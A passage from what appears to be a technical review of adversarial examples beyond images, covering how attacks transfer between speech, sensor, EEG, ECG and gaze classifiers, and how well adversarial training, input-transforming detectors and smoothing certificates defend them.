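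In their survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, which differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make one copy output a chosen sentence, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 adversarial examples made another copy output that sentence. They then made 239,968 examples with another attack, PGD, and none of those transferred either. Transfer failed even between copies trained with the same seed, data and settings, which the researchers attribute to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training.

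This test was very demanding because an example counted only if the other model produced the attacker's exact sentence, so the zeros don't show how often it made a different mistake. The survey also tried an easier target, the transcription the surrogate already ranked second. Of the examples the surrogate misread with high confidence, 40% transferred, compared with 6.5% of the low-confidence ones.

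### Six factors

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why adversarial examples rarely transfer between speech recognisers by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies and made 4,050 adversarial examples, each designed to make one copy output a chosen digit. Another copy output that digit 42% of the time, compared with 100% between small image networks trained on handwritten digits.

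| Factor | Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | 42% |
| Input type | images of digits instead of sound | 19% |
| MFCC features | trainable layers instead | 60% |
| Recurrent layer | convolutional layer instead | 88% |
| Output type | one label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary size | 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
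| Sequence length | four words instead of one | 4% |

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise the frequencies in a frame using a fixed procedure that weights them roughly as the human ear does. Abdullah and colleagues think this procedure discards fine detail and so gives the network smoother class boundaries. Replacing the recurrent layer, which passes information from each frame to the next, more than doubled the transfer rate, though the reason is less clear.

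Changing the output type helped the attacker most. When the network labels every frame, the second model has to assign the right character to each one, and a few errors can turn "cat" into "hat". A larger vocabulary adds more possible wrong answers. The copies with 30 words also gave the same output less often on unaltered recordings, which may account for part of the drop in transfer.

The effect of sequence length is nearly what we would expect if each word transferred independently. At 42% per word, all four words would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3.1% of the time, close to the measured 4%. But the same calculation predicts 7% for a three-word target like "open the door", and none of the survey's 2,253 Carlini-Wagner examples with that target transferred. The size of DeepSpeech and its vocabulary must account for much of the difference.

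The result for input type is the oddest of the six, since adversarial images transferred less often than adversarial sound. To feed images into a speech recogniser, Abdullah and colleagues unrolled each one into a single line of 16,384 values, which separates neighbouring pixels. The low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence about images in general. Even so, the kind of data seems to matter less than what the model does with it. Adversarial handwritten digits transferred at 19% between speech recognisers and 100% between image networks, although the attacks and image sizes also differed. Adversarial spoken digits transferred at 42% or 99%, depending on the form of the output.

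Abdullah and colleagues expected real speech recognisers to remain resistant to targeted transfer, because they cannot work without large vocabularies and long outputs.

### Pretraining reverses the result

That expectation soon proved wrong for a new type of recogniser, which uses self-supervised pretraining. The network first learns from unlabelled speech, typically by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller amount of transcribed speech.

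*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reported the first sign that targeted attacks can pass between speech recognition models that share pretraining. It compared each model's transcript with the attacker's intended sentence using the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of that sentence. A lower rate means a more successful attack. When attacks made for one model were tried on another, the rate was as low as 48% between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, wav2vec 2.0, and at least 86% between models without such pretraining.

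Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then built a stronger attack. They optimised each perturbation on two pretrained surrogates at once and used a third model to choose which version to keep. They also left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the attack and keeps the perturbation from relying on features specific to them. The perturbation had a thousandth of the power of the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. They tested 85 recordings on 12 other models. They measured targeted success as one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. They measured untargeted success as the word error rate against the true sentence, capped at 100%.

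| Target models | Number | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained on speech like the surrogates' | 6 | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Pretrained on other or mixed speech | 2 | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

A success rate of 50% means about half the words matched, so these figures are not directly comparable with the survey's count of whole sentences. The last column is equally relevant to the image finding, because even the models that resisted the attacker's sentence got most of the words wrong. Untargeted transfer therefore worked on all 12 models.

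The pretrained models were also more accurate, which could have explained why attacks transferred to them more easily. Olivier and colleagues checked this with two wav2vec 2.0 models that both had word error rates of about 11% on clean speech. The first was pretrained and then trained on ten hours of transcribed speech, while the second was trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech without pretraining. Attacks built on larger pretrained models made the first model output about 43% of the target characters correctly, compared with 7% to 11% for the second. This is good evidence that pretraining itself makes attacks transfer more easily.

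Their explanation is that an attack with a precise target transfers only if the two models share many features. Speech contains many redundant cues, and a network trained only to transcribe can rely on a few of them, so two such networks may use different ones. A network trained to predict hidden sections of speech has to learn nearly all of the cues, so two of these networks overlap more. They did not measure this overlap directly, but they did test whether attacks with more precise targets transfer less often. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks transferred more than 30% of the time when they had to control only the top class. When they also had to control the order of the next few classes, the rate fell towards 10%, while white-box success stayed above 95%. They also tried a less precise target on small speech models without pretraining. An attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start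 of a transcription transferred between these models 18% of the time.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Attacks transfer well between some pretrained speech recognisers but poorly between others. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), untargeted perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, another self-supervised model, from 2% to as much as 19%. They changed the rate by only about 1.5 points on Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech and takes a spectrogram as input. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that most attacks made on Whisper also transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

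Results on commercial services vary too. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports 100% success against online services and voice-controlled devices with examples made without any queries. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which perturbs private speech to prevent its transcription, reports that one rival method succeeded on 64% of recordings with Alibaba's recogniser but on fewer than 40% with three others.

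Transfer is now most serious when a private model began as a copy of a public one. An earlier attack had transferred from Kaldi, an open speech recogniser, to the commercial service iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech, and the 2020 survey had already suggested that iFlytek was probably using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi et al., 2026) tested whether adversarial examples transfer from four large public speech models, including two versions of Whisper, to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker had access only to the public model and aimed to cause any wrong transcription. The attacks raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

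Their defence trains the private model on perturbations computed from the public model and on others computed from both models' gradients. It also keeps the private model's internal response to altered speech close to the public model's response to clean speech. This lowered the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%, but raised it on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knew the method and trained a surrogate with it raised the error rate to between 37% and 49% on the Polish and Portuguese models tested.

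The failures of 2020 therefore came from targeting an exact sentence across models that had learned different features, not from sound itself. Untargeted attacks commonly transfer between speech models, and targeted attacks transfer when the models share pretraining or the target is simple. The image finding holds in its weak form, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the pair of models.

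### Wearable sensors: models, people, positions and datasets

Models for wearable sensors can differ in more than their architecture. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) distinguished four kinds of difference, using accelerometer recordings from three datasets. In UCI, 30 people wore a phone at the waist. In MHEALTH, ten people wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people went about their normal day with devices placed wherever they liked. The data ranged from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.5 is a quarter of the full range, far more than image attacks usually allow.

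| Surrogate and target differ in | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model (iterative attack, budget 0.5) | 52% to 90% | 0% to 72% |
| People | mostly high, lower on Daily Log | mostly failed |
| Position: wrist to chest | above 90% at best | up to 80% |
| Position: ankle to wrist | up to 98% | 0% |
| Position: chest to ankle | 0% to 40% | almost 0% |
| Dataset: UCI to MHEALTH | up to 40% | 0% |
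| Dataset: Daily Log to UCI | up to 83% | up to 12% |

In the first row, the surrogate was a neural network with 45 summary features as input, and the targets included a support vector machine, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Untargeted examples transferred well between all of them. Hagestedt and colleagues likewise saw examples transfer from a support vector machine to a random forest on gaze data.

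The attacks that worked best on the surrogate often transferred poorly. On the UCI features, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the surrogate every time but fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier only 7% of the time, while FGSM fooled that classifier 81% of the time. Carlini-Wagner examples lie just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and another model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. FGSM also beat the iterative attack at every perturbation budget when examples were transferred between Daily Log and UCI. The finding that iterative attacks are stronger therefore doesn't always hold when examples are transferred to another model.

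The transfer figures for datasets overstate the threat, because the 83% came from a perturbation budget of 0.9, or 45% of the full range. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM examples transferred from Daily Log to UCI 12% of the time and from UCI to MHEALTH 0.1% of the time.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the overall pattern to shared features, much as Olivier and colleagues do for speech. To roughly measure how much the models shared, they tested each target model on the surrogate's unaltered data. Targeted attacks generally transferred more often when the target model was more accurate on that data. For example, the models trained on different halves of the people in Daily Log were only 25% and 34% accurate on each other's data, and targeted attacks between them failed completely.

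The results across body positions fit this explanation less well. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the 80% targeted transfer from wrist to chest to the two sensors being close together. But the wrist and chest models were only 19% and 24% accurate on each other's data. The ankle and wrist models were about as inaccurate on each other's data, and targeted transfer between them was 0%. The target class was "sitting", and the chest model may have tended to choose it for unfamiliar wrist signals. Tests with several target classes would show whether that explains the 80%.

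Evidence from other signals also suggests that untargeted attacks transfer between architectures. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026), perturbations made on a recurrent network also disrupted other types of network. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested transfer among four forecasting models, and its attack increased the targets' errors nearly twice as much as the next best method did.

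### What this implies for gaze classifiers

Most of the six factors suggest that gaze models are easy to attack. The reading classifier picks one of three classes, so output type, vocabulary size and sequence length offer little protection. Eye-writing systems are an exception because they output a series of characters. A targeted attack on a whole message should be much harder to transfer than one on a single character.

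Recurrent layers might help some gaze classifiers, such as the cybersickness networks that Kundu and colleagues attacked, but not those that use only convolutions or transformers. The closest equivalent of MFCCs is the step that turns eye positions into fixations and saccades. Like MFCCs, it discards fine detail, and two systems may define fixations differently. A perturbation barely large enough to break a fixation when the radius is set to 0.05 may have no effect when it is set to 0.06. The experiment on input type was too artificial to support conclusions about gaze.

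Of the four differences that Sah and Ghasemzadeh studied, a difference in people may protect the least against transferred attacks in activity recognition. The reading classifier worked well on people it had not trained on, so much of what it learned applies to everyone. Identifying people is different because each person is a class. A surrogate trained on other people has no class for the victim, so the attacker would need a recording of the victim as a target.

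Eye trackers differ from one another in sampling rate, noise and coordinates, though they have no real equivalent of the difference between wrist and ankle sensors. Suppose a perturbation made for 120 samples a second moves neighbouring samples by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the target's software averages groups of four samples to get 30 a second, the perturbation cancels out. Averaging would not remove a slower change spread over many samples.

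Differences between tasks are probably the greatest obstacle to transfer. A surrogate that distinguishes comics from newspapers has no output for cybersickness, so an attacker cannot use it to define a targeted attack on a cybersickness model. The attacker could still try to disrupt features that both models use.

Shared pretraining could remove some of this protection, and motion-sensor research is already moving toward it. *EdgeHAR* (2026) pretrains one model on three datasets and adapts it to a fourth using 2% of that dataset's data, which raises accuracy from 54–63% to 86–92%. If gaze researchers adopt a public pretrained model, an attacker could download it and use it to attack the private versions built on it, as Nafez and colleagues did with speech. Differences between trackers and users would then offer less protection, because every version would start from the same features.

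## Do defences developed on images protect sensor classifiers?

Research on image classifiers has found that adversarial training works but usually lowers accuracy on clean images, that many other defences fail against attackers who know about them, and that robustness proofs cover only small perturbations. Retraining on adversarial examples only partly protected Hagestedt and colleagues' gaze classifier. For other signals, evidence on these three findings comes mainly from brain and heart recordings, speech and general time series.

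### Adversarial training on brain recordings

Early EEG studies, including one by Li and colleagues and one by Meng and colleagues, found that robust training clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings, as it does on images. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), who cite both studies in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, suspected that differences between recording sessions caused the drop. Brain signals vary from person to person and from day to day, so a network trained on one session faces somewhat different data in the next.

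Their remedy is to put all sessions on a common scale before adversarial training, using an existing method called Euclidean alignment. Each trial is a matrix $X_n$ with one row per electrode and one column per moment. For the $N$ trials of a session, the method computes an average matrix and uses it to rescale every trial:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_n X_n^\top, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_n$$

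The diagonal of $\bar{R}$ holds the average power at each electrode, and the other entries show how strongly pairs of electrodes vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated electrodes have average powers of 4 and 9 in one session and 16 and 9 in the next. Alignment divides the first electrode's values by 2 in the first session and by 4 in the second, and the other electrode's values by 3 in both. Each electrode then has an average power of 1 in both sessions. When electrodes are correlated, alignment also mixes their signals to remove the correlation. The method needs no labels, and a live system can update $\bar{R}$ after every trial.

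Chen and colleagues tested this on recordings of nine people who imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. They trained a separate network for each person on one day's data and tested it on another day's. The table gives accuracy for EEGNet, which has only 1,676 parameters. The budgets are L-infinity limits in multiples of the signal's standard deviation.

| Training of EEGNet | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.03 | AutoAttack, 0.05 |
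| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, not aligned | 60.78% | 35.64% | 7.32% | 0.94% |
| PGD at 0.01, not aligned | 55.99% | 48.28% | 33.71% | 20.95% |
| Ordinary, aligned | 69.79% | 57.46% | 34.49% | 18.45% |
| PGD at 0.01, aligned | 73.28% | 66.78% | 51.09% | 36.34% |
| PGD at 0.05, aligned | 67.48% | 64.74% | 59.19% | 53.00% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points without alignment but raised it by 3.5 points with alignment. With alignment, it also raised accuracy under the 0.03 attack from 34.49% to 51.09%. At a training budget of 0.05, however, clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary training on aligned data.

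These budgets are all smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which is about an eighth of a standard deviation, or 2.5 times the largest one here. An EEG trial has 22,000 values, about seven times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, which may be why such small changes reduced the undefended network's accuracy to below 1%.

Alignment alone is an unreliable defence. It raised EEGNet's accuracy under attack on this dataset, but on a six-class dataset it lowered accuracy under the 0.03 attack from 4.44% to 0.52%. The attacks were applied after alignment, so the same budget allows different changes to the electrode voltages in aligned and unaligned tests. Comparisons within each condition are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

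### Is the gain an effect of little data?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other datasets. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy EEGNet gained or lost from PGD training at 0.01. The last two datasets record the brain's response to a flash or other event the user is waiting for, a response that spelling systems rely on.

| Dataset | Not aligned | Aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
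| Four imagined movements | −4.79 | +3.49 |
| Six imagined movements | −1.14 | +8.27 |
| Two imagined movements | −0.28 | +3.40 |
| P300 responses | −1.02 | +2.25 |
| Other event responses | +0.76 | +0.82 |

Without alignment, the loss of clean accuracy was large on only one dataset, and two larger networks showed the same pattern. So even without alignment, the finding about clean accuracy from image classifiers holds only weakly for EEG at this budget.

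One plausible reason is the amount of data. In the four-movement experiment, each network learned from 288 trials, compared with 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. A network with so little data can easily fit accidental details, and training on altered copies discourages this. In work on images, Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a slight gain in accuracy on clean handwritten digits in 2014. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were few, but lowered it as the training set grew. Xie and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, used adversarial examples to reduce overfitting in image classifiers, normalising these examples separately from clean images.

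Two of the EEG results fit this explanation. On the dataset of four imagined movements, EEGNet reached its best clean accuracy with a training budget of 0.01, while the two larger networks, which can overfit more, did best at 0.03. Pretraining the networks on other people's recordings also shrank the benefit on that dataset. With alignment, EEGNet's gain fell from 3.49 to 2.12 points, and the other two networks' gains fell below half a point. Without alignment, EEGNet lost 4.79 points without pretraining and 7.51 with it.

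The six-movement dataset fits less well, because EEGNet's gain there was still 8.42 points after pretraining. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training trials on this dataset and found a gain at every size, but the dataset has only 480 trials per person. The gain is probably not specific to EEG. Alignment seems to remove a difference between sessions that adversarial training handles badly, and the shortage of data then lets adversarial examples improve accuracy. An experiment with tens of thousands of trials per person would test this much better.

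Searches in December 2026 found no independent replication. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a review from the same group, reports that adding data augmentation further improved accuracy and robustness. One would expect this if the networks were short of data. The 2026 comparison of EEG networks by Chowdhury and Hossain does not test alignment.

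The same formula could align gaze recordings, since their calibration also differs between sessions. But the matrix for gaze would record how far the eyes moved horizontally and vertically, which depends partly on what the person was reading. If one session contained only comics and another only newspapers, alignment would erase some of the difference the classifier needs. The imagined-movement experiments avoid this problem because each session contains every class.

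### Adversarial training on heart recordings

In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) also don't report how much the defences they tested reduce clean accuracy. They compared several defences on PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, under the smoothed attack that Han and colleagues designed. The table gives F1 scores.

| Defence | Clean | Under smoothed attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
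| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training gave the best protection, and the network's score on clean data was within 0.001 of the undefended network's. However, Jia and Liao trained the network on the same attack they tested it with, which gave it an advantage. In *SCAR*, their separate paper on universal perturbations, a network trained on SCAR examples had almost no resistance to PGD, so 0.712 is probably too high an estimate of the protection against other attacks.

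CPR, their own method, trains the network to separate the shape of the heartbeat from the background and to classify by that shape. They prefer it because adversarial training takes so much computation, but that computation is done only once, during training, and a hospital using the network would not notice it. CPR matches the F1 score of randomised smoothing under one attack, but it comes with no certificate, although they describe it as matching smoothing's "certified robustness".

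### Training against stretched signals

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, kept adversarial training but changed how it measures a perturbation. Their method, RO-TS, solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{a_1, \dots, a_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L(f_\theta(x_i + a_i), y_i) - \lambda\, d(x_i, x_i + a_i) \Big]$$

There is no fixed budget. The perturbation $a_i$ can grow as long as the extra loss outweighs the penalty $\lambda d$. The distance $d$ is a relative of DTW. For each way $\pi$ of matching the two series in order, let $d_\pi$ be the total distance between matched values. DTW takes the smallest $d_\pi$, while RO-TS combines all of them:

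$$d = -\nu \log \sum_\pi \exp(-d_\pi / \nu)$$

Suppose there are only two possible matchings, with totals of 1 and 2. DTW gives 1. The formula gives 0.69 when $\nu$ is 1, and almost exactly 1 when $\nu$ is 0.1. Unlike DTW, the combined distance changes smoothly, so it has a gradient. Computing it in full takes time proportional to the square of the series length. RO-TS instead samples some of the matchings at each step and keeps a running average, which makes the time proportional to the length.

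Belkhouja and colleagues trained convolutional networks on nine datasets and tested them against FGSM attacks, PGD attacks and random noise. Networks trained with RO-TS were in most cases more accurate than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. A version of RO-TS that used Euclidean distance did significantly worse than the original on three datasets (heartbeats, finger gestures and racket sports) and about as well on two others.

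It is surprising that a network trained against PGD resists PGD less well than one trained against something else. The PGD-trained network may have had weaker training. Belkhouja and colleagues describe this training as adding adversarial examples to the training data. If they generated these examples only once, the network never trained on attacks against its updated parameters. The comparison with Euclidean distance avoids this problem, but a given $\lambda$ allows perturbations of different sizes under the two distances.

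They also did not test RO-TS against attacks that stretch or shift the signal, although the same three researchers had designed one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can help on time series, but it does much less to show that the training needs a special distance measure.

### Transforming the input

CardioDefense, the ECG denoiser that did worse than no defence, is one of the defences that transform the input to remove or expose a perturbation. These defences are popular because they need no retraining, but adaptive attacks have broken most of them on images.

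In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) argued that speech is partly an exception. Their detector transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. This relies on adversarial perturbations being more fragile than ordinary speech. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com", but after the transformation it produced nearly the original sentence.

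They tried five transformations. Three are simple: filtering out high and low frequencies, rounding each sample to 6 bits (quantisation), and lowering the sampling rate and raising it again. The other two rebuild the sound from a reduced description of it. Mel inversion keeps only the loudness in 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the vocal tract as a filter, then passes random noise through that filter to recreate the speech. With each of the five transformations, they detected adversarial examples from four existing attacks with 83% to 100% accuracy.

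Hussain and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that gives the target sentence $\tau$ both with and without the transformation $g$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} \; L(x + \delta, \tau) + L(g(x + \delta), \tau)$$

Whenever the attack succeeds, it runs again with the limit $\epsilon$ lowered by a fifth. The table gives the average L-infinity size of the final perturbations, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. A detector with an AUC of 1 separates adversarial from clean recordings perfectly, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance.

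| Transformation | Starting limit | Final size | Loudness relative to speech | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | n/a |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |
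| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |

The three simple transformations failed, just as they do on images. Mel inversion and LPC kept working until the perturbation was more than 25 times as large as the one that fools an undefended recogniser. A perturbation that large is far louder than the background noise of a quiet room, which is about 31 dB below speech.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that "not all learnings" about defences that transform the input carry over from images to speech. They say this is because a recurrent speech recogniser outputs a character for every frame, and each character also depends on other frames. An attacker therefore has to make the recogniser output the whole target sentence both with and without the transformation, whereas an attacker on images only needs both versions to land in the same wrong class.

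This explanation is incomplete, because all five transformations protected the same recurrent network, yet filtering raised the necessary perturbation only from 81 to 92. The success of Mel inversion and LPC must depend more on how much of the waveform they discard. A perturbation survives them only if it changes the parts of the sound that carry speech, and people can hear those changes.

A stronger attack may also be possible. A standard approximation of the gradient did not work for Mel inversion and LPC, so Hussain and colleagues had to write differentiable versions of both, and better ones may exist. They also tried only to produce one of four fixed phrases. Changing a single word of the original sentence would probably be much easier and could be just as harmful.

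The failure of an earlier detector of adversarial speech is a reason for caution. The detector compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript, on the assumption that a perturbation would stop working once the recording was cut. Hussain and colleagues report that a later attack, which accounted for several possible cuts, fooled the detector every time.

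WaveGuard has not had a comparable test. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) used it to detect examples from a new black-box attack, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the defence in full. A short search in December 2026 found no later white-box attack on it, so the claim stands mainly because nobody seems to have challenged it. Even on WaveGuard's own figures, the image finding holds for three of the five transformations, and for the other two if the attacker accepts audible noise.

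Newer detectors for time series have the same gap. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of tampering in a signal's frequencies, then chooses a classifier that resisted similar attacks in the past. The paper tests it against seven standard attacks, such as FGSM and DeepFool, none of which was designed to evade a frequency check.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate removes the worry about stronger attacks, and randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to get one. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 size below

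$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

The defender can only estimate $p$ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99.3%, so the radius is at most 2.46σ. A larger radius needs more copies or more noise. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time spent sampling for every prediction as the method's main weakness.

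Researchers have applied smoothing to signals in several ways. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) lists earlier uses in forecasting, and Belkhouja and Doppa's certificate combines smoothing with limits on summary statistics. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts a version developed for images, which measures the size of a perturbation by how much of the signal moves and how far.

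Smoothing can be applied to gaze classifiers even when a fixation rule blocks the gradient, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. But the noise needed to cover tracker error would obscure almost all fixations. A 45-second window at 30 samples a second contains 2,700 horizontal and vertical positions. If each can be wrong by 0.01, the tracker error assumed earlier, the L2 size of the total error is 0.01 × √2,700 = 0.52. With 1,000 noisy copies, covering that error takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.21, or a fifth of the field of view, on every sample.

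### A certificate for DTW

An L2 certificate also guarantees little against small delays, which can produce a large L2 distance. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certificate for DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each stretch of a signal and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The certificate guarantees, with a 0.1% chance of error from sampling, that replacing the input with any series within DTW distance $e$ of it won't switch the alarm on or off.

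The method starts with ordinary smoothing. The detector scores 1,000 noisy copies of a window of 50 time steps and uses the median score. Suppose an attacker makes a change with an L2 size of 0.5, equal to the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. The new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original scores. If the 84th percentile is below the threshold, no change of that size can set off a false alarm. The L2 radius $r$ is the largest size for which this guarantee holds.

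Liu and colleagues then convert $r$ into a DTW radius. They let DTW match values up to four time steps apart. For each time step, they take the highest and lowest values of the original series within four steps on either side, which form an envelope around the series. An altered value inside the envelope may add nothing to the DTW distance, because DTW may match it to a nearby value in the original series. The part of a value that lies outside the envelope always adds to the distance.

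Let the slack at a step be the furthest a value can move without leaving the envelope, and let $R$ be the L2 size of all the slacks together. If $r$ is no larger than $R$, an attacker could hide the whole change inside the envelope, and the certified DTW radius is zero. If $r$ is larger, Liu and colleagues give the radius as

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

where $M$ is the largest slack at any single step.

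This formula overstates the certified radius. It assumes that an attacker minimises the excess outside the envelope by putting it all at one step. Spreading the excess over all steps in proportion to their slack leaves less outside, only $r - R$. For example, if $r$ is 1 and a series alternates between 0 and 0.1 for 50 steps, the slack is 0.1 everywhere, so $R$ is 0.71 and the formula gives a radius of 0.61. A second series that alternates in the opposite order, between 0.142 and −0.042, has an L2 distance of 1.004 from the first, so the smoothing guarantee does not cover it. But its DTW distance from the first is at most 0.36, well inside the supposedly certified radius. The correct radius, $r - R$, is 0.29.

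Some of the reported radii are also larger than the sampling allows. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, $r$ cannot exceed 1.23, and the DTW radius is never larger than $r$, yet the results include DTW radii of up to 2.35. The table below gives results at $\sigma$ = 0.5 for some of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, and its radii are therefore best read as upper limits.

| Dataset and detector | F1 before | F1 with defence | Windows with a radius above zero | Mean radius |
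| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.89% | 0.351 |
| Water, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
| SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.56% | 0.013 |
| Credit card, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

The credit card row shows why a high certified share can be worthless. The defended detector finds almost no fraud, but nearly all of its answers are certified, because a certificate guarantees only that an answer will not change. The defence changed the F1 score much less in most other combinations, and raised it in several.

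The new defence also performed better than ordinary smoothing under a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0. On UCR-1, the F1 score was 0.084 with no defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing (certified for L2), and 0.948 with the new defence. The DTW certificate probably did not cause this improvement, because it attaches a radius to each answer without changing the answer. The median score and an added denoising step are more likely causes.

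The defence covers fewer windows as they get longer or as more warping is allowed. In tests with COUTA on server data, 93% of 10-step windows had a radius above zero, but only 41% of 200-step windows did. For 50-step windows, letting DTW match values ten steps apart instead of two lowered the share from 83% to 71%, because a wider envelope has more slack. Every decision also takes 1,000 runs of the detector.

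Gaze signals would be a hard case for this method because most windows contain many saccades. If the eye crosses 0.3 of the field of view between two samples, both samples have a slack of 0.3, even when DTW can shift values by only one step. This makes $R$ at least 0.42, so with 1,000 copies the noise would need a standard deviation above 0.17 for any certified radius to be possible. That is more than three times the 0.05 radius that defines a fixation in the reading classifier.

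## Can an attacker alter the real signal, and not only the stored data?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers altered a stored recording and gave it to the classifier. An attacker outside the laboratory first has to reach the signal, and can do so at four points in a gaze system.

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye and lighting | what the camera films | presence near the user, or control of the room or screen |
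| Camera image | pixels, before software estimates gaze | software between the camera and the gaze estimator |
| Gaze stream | estimated eye positions | software that can rewrite the tracker's output |
| Features | summary numbers such as fixation rate | the inside of the classifier's own program |

Hagestedt and colleagues changed the features, and Kundu and colleagues changed both the gaze stream and head movements. Both results therefore apply to an attacker who already has software inside the system. Such an attacker could often overwrite the classifier's answer directly, so an adversarial example is more useful when the classifier runs elsewhere, such as on a company's server that receives gaze data from a headset.

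An attacker who alters the signal at the eye does not need access to the software, but the effect must persist through the camera, the gaze estimator and any filtering to reach the classifier.

### Attacks on the camera image

Webcam-based systems usually estimate gaze with a neural network that takes a photograph of the face or eyes as input, so the findings from image classifiers apply directly. The only difference is that the network outputs a direction instead of a class.

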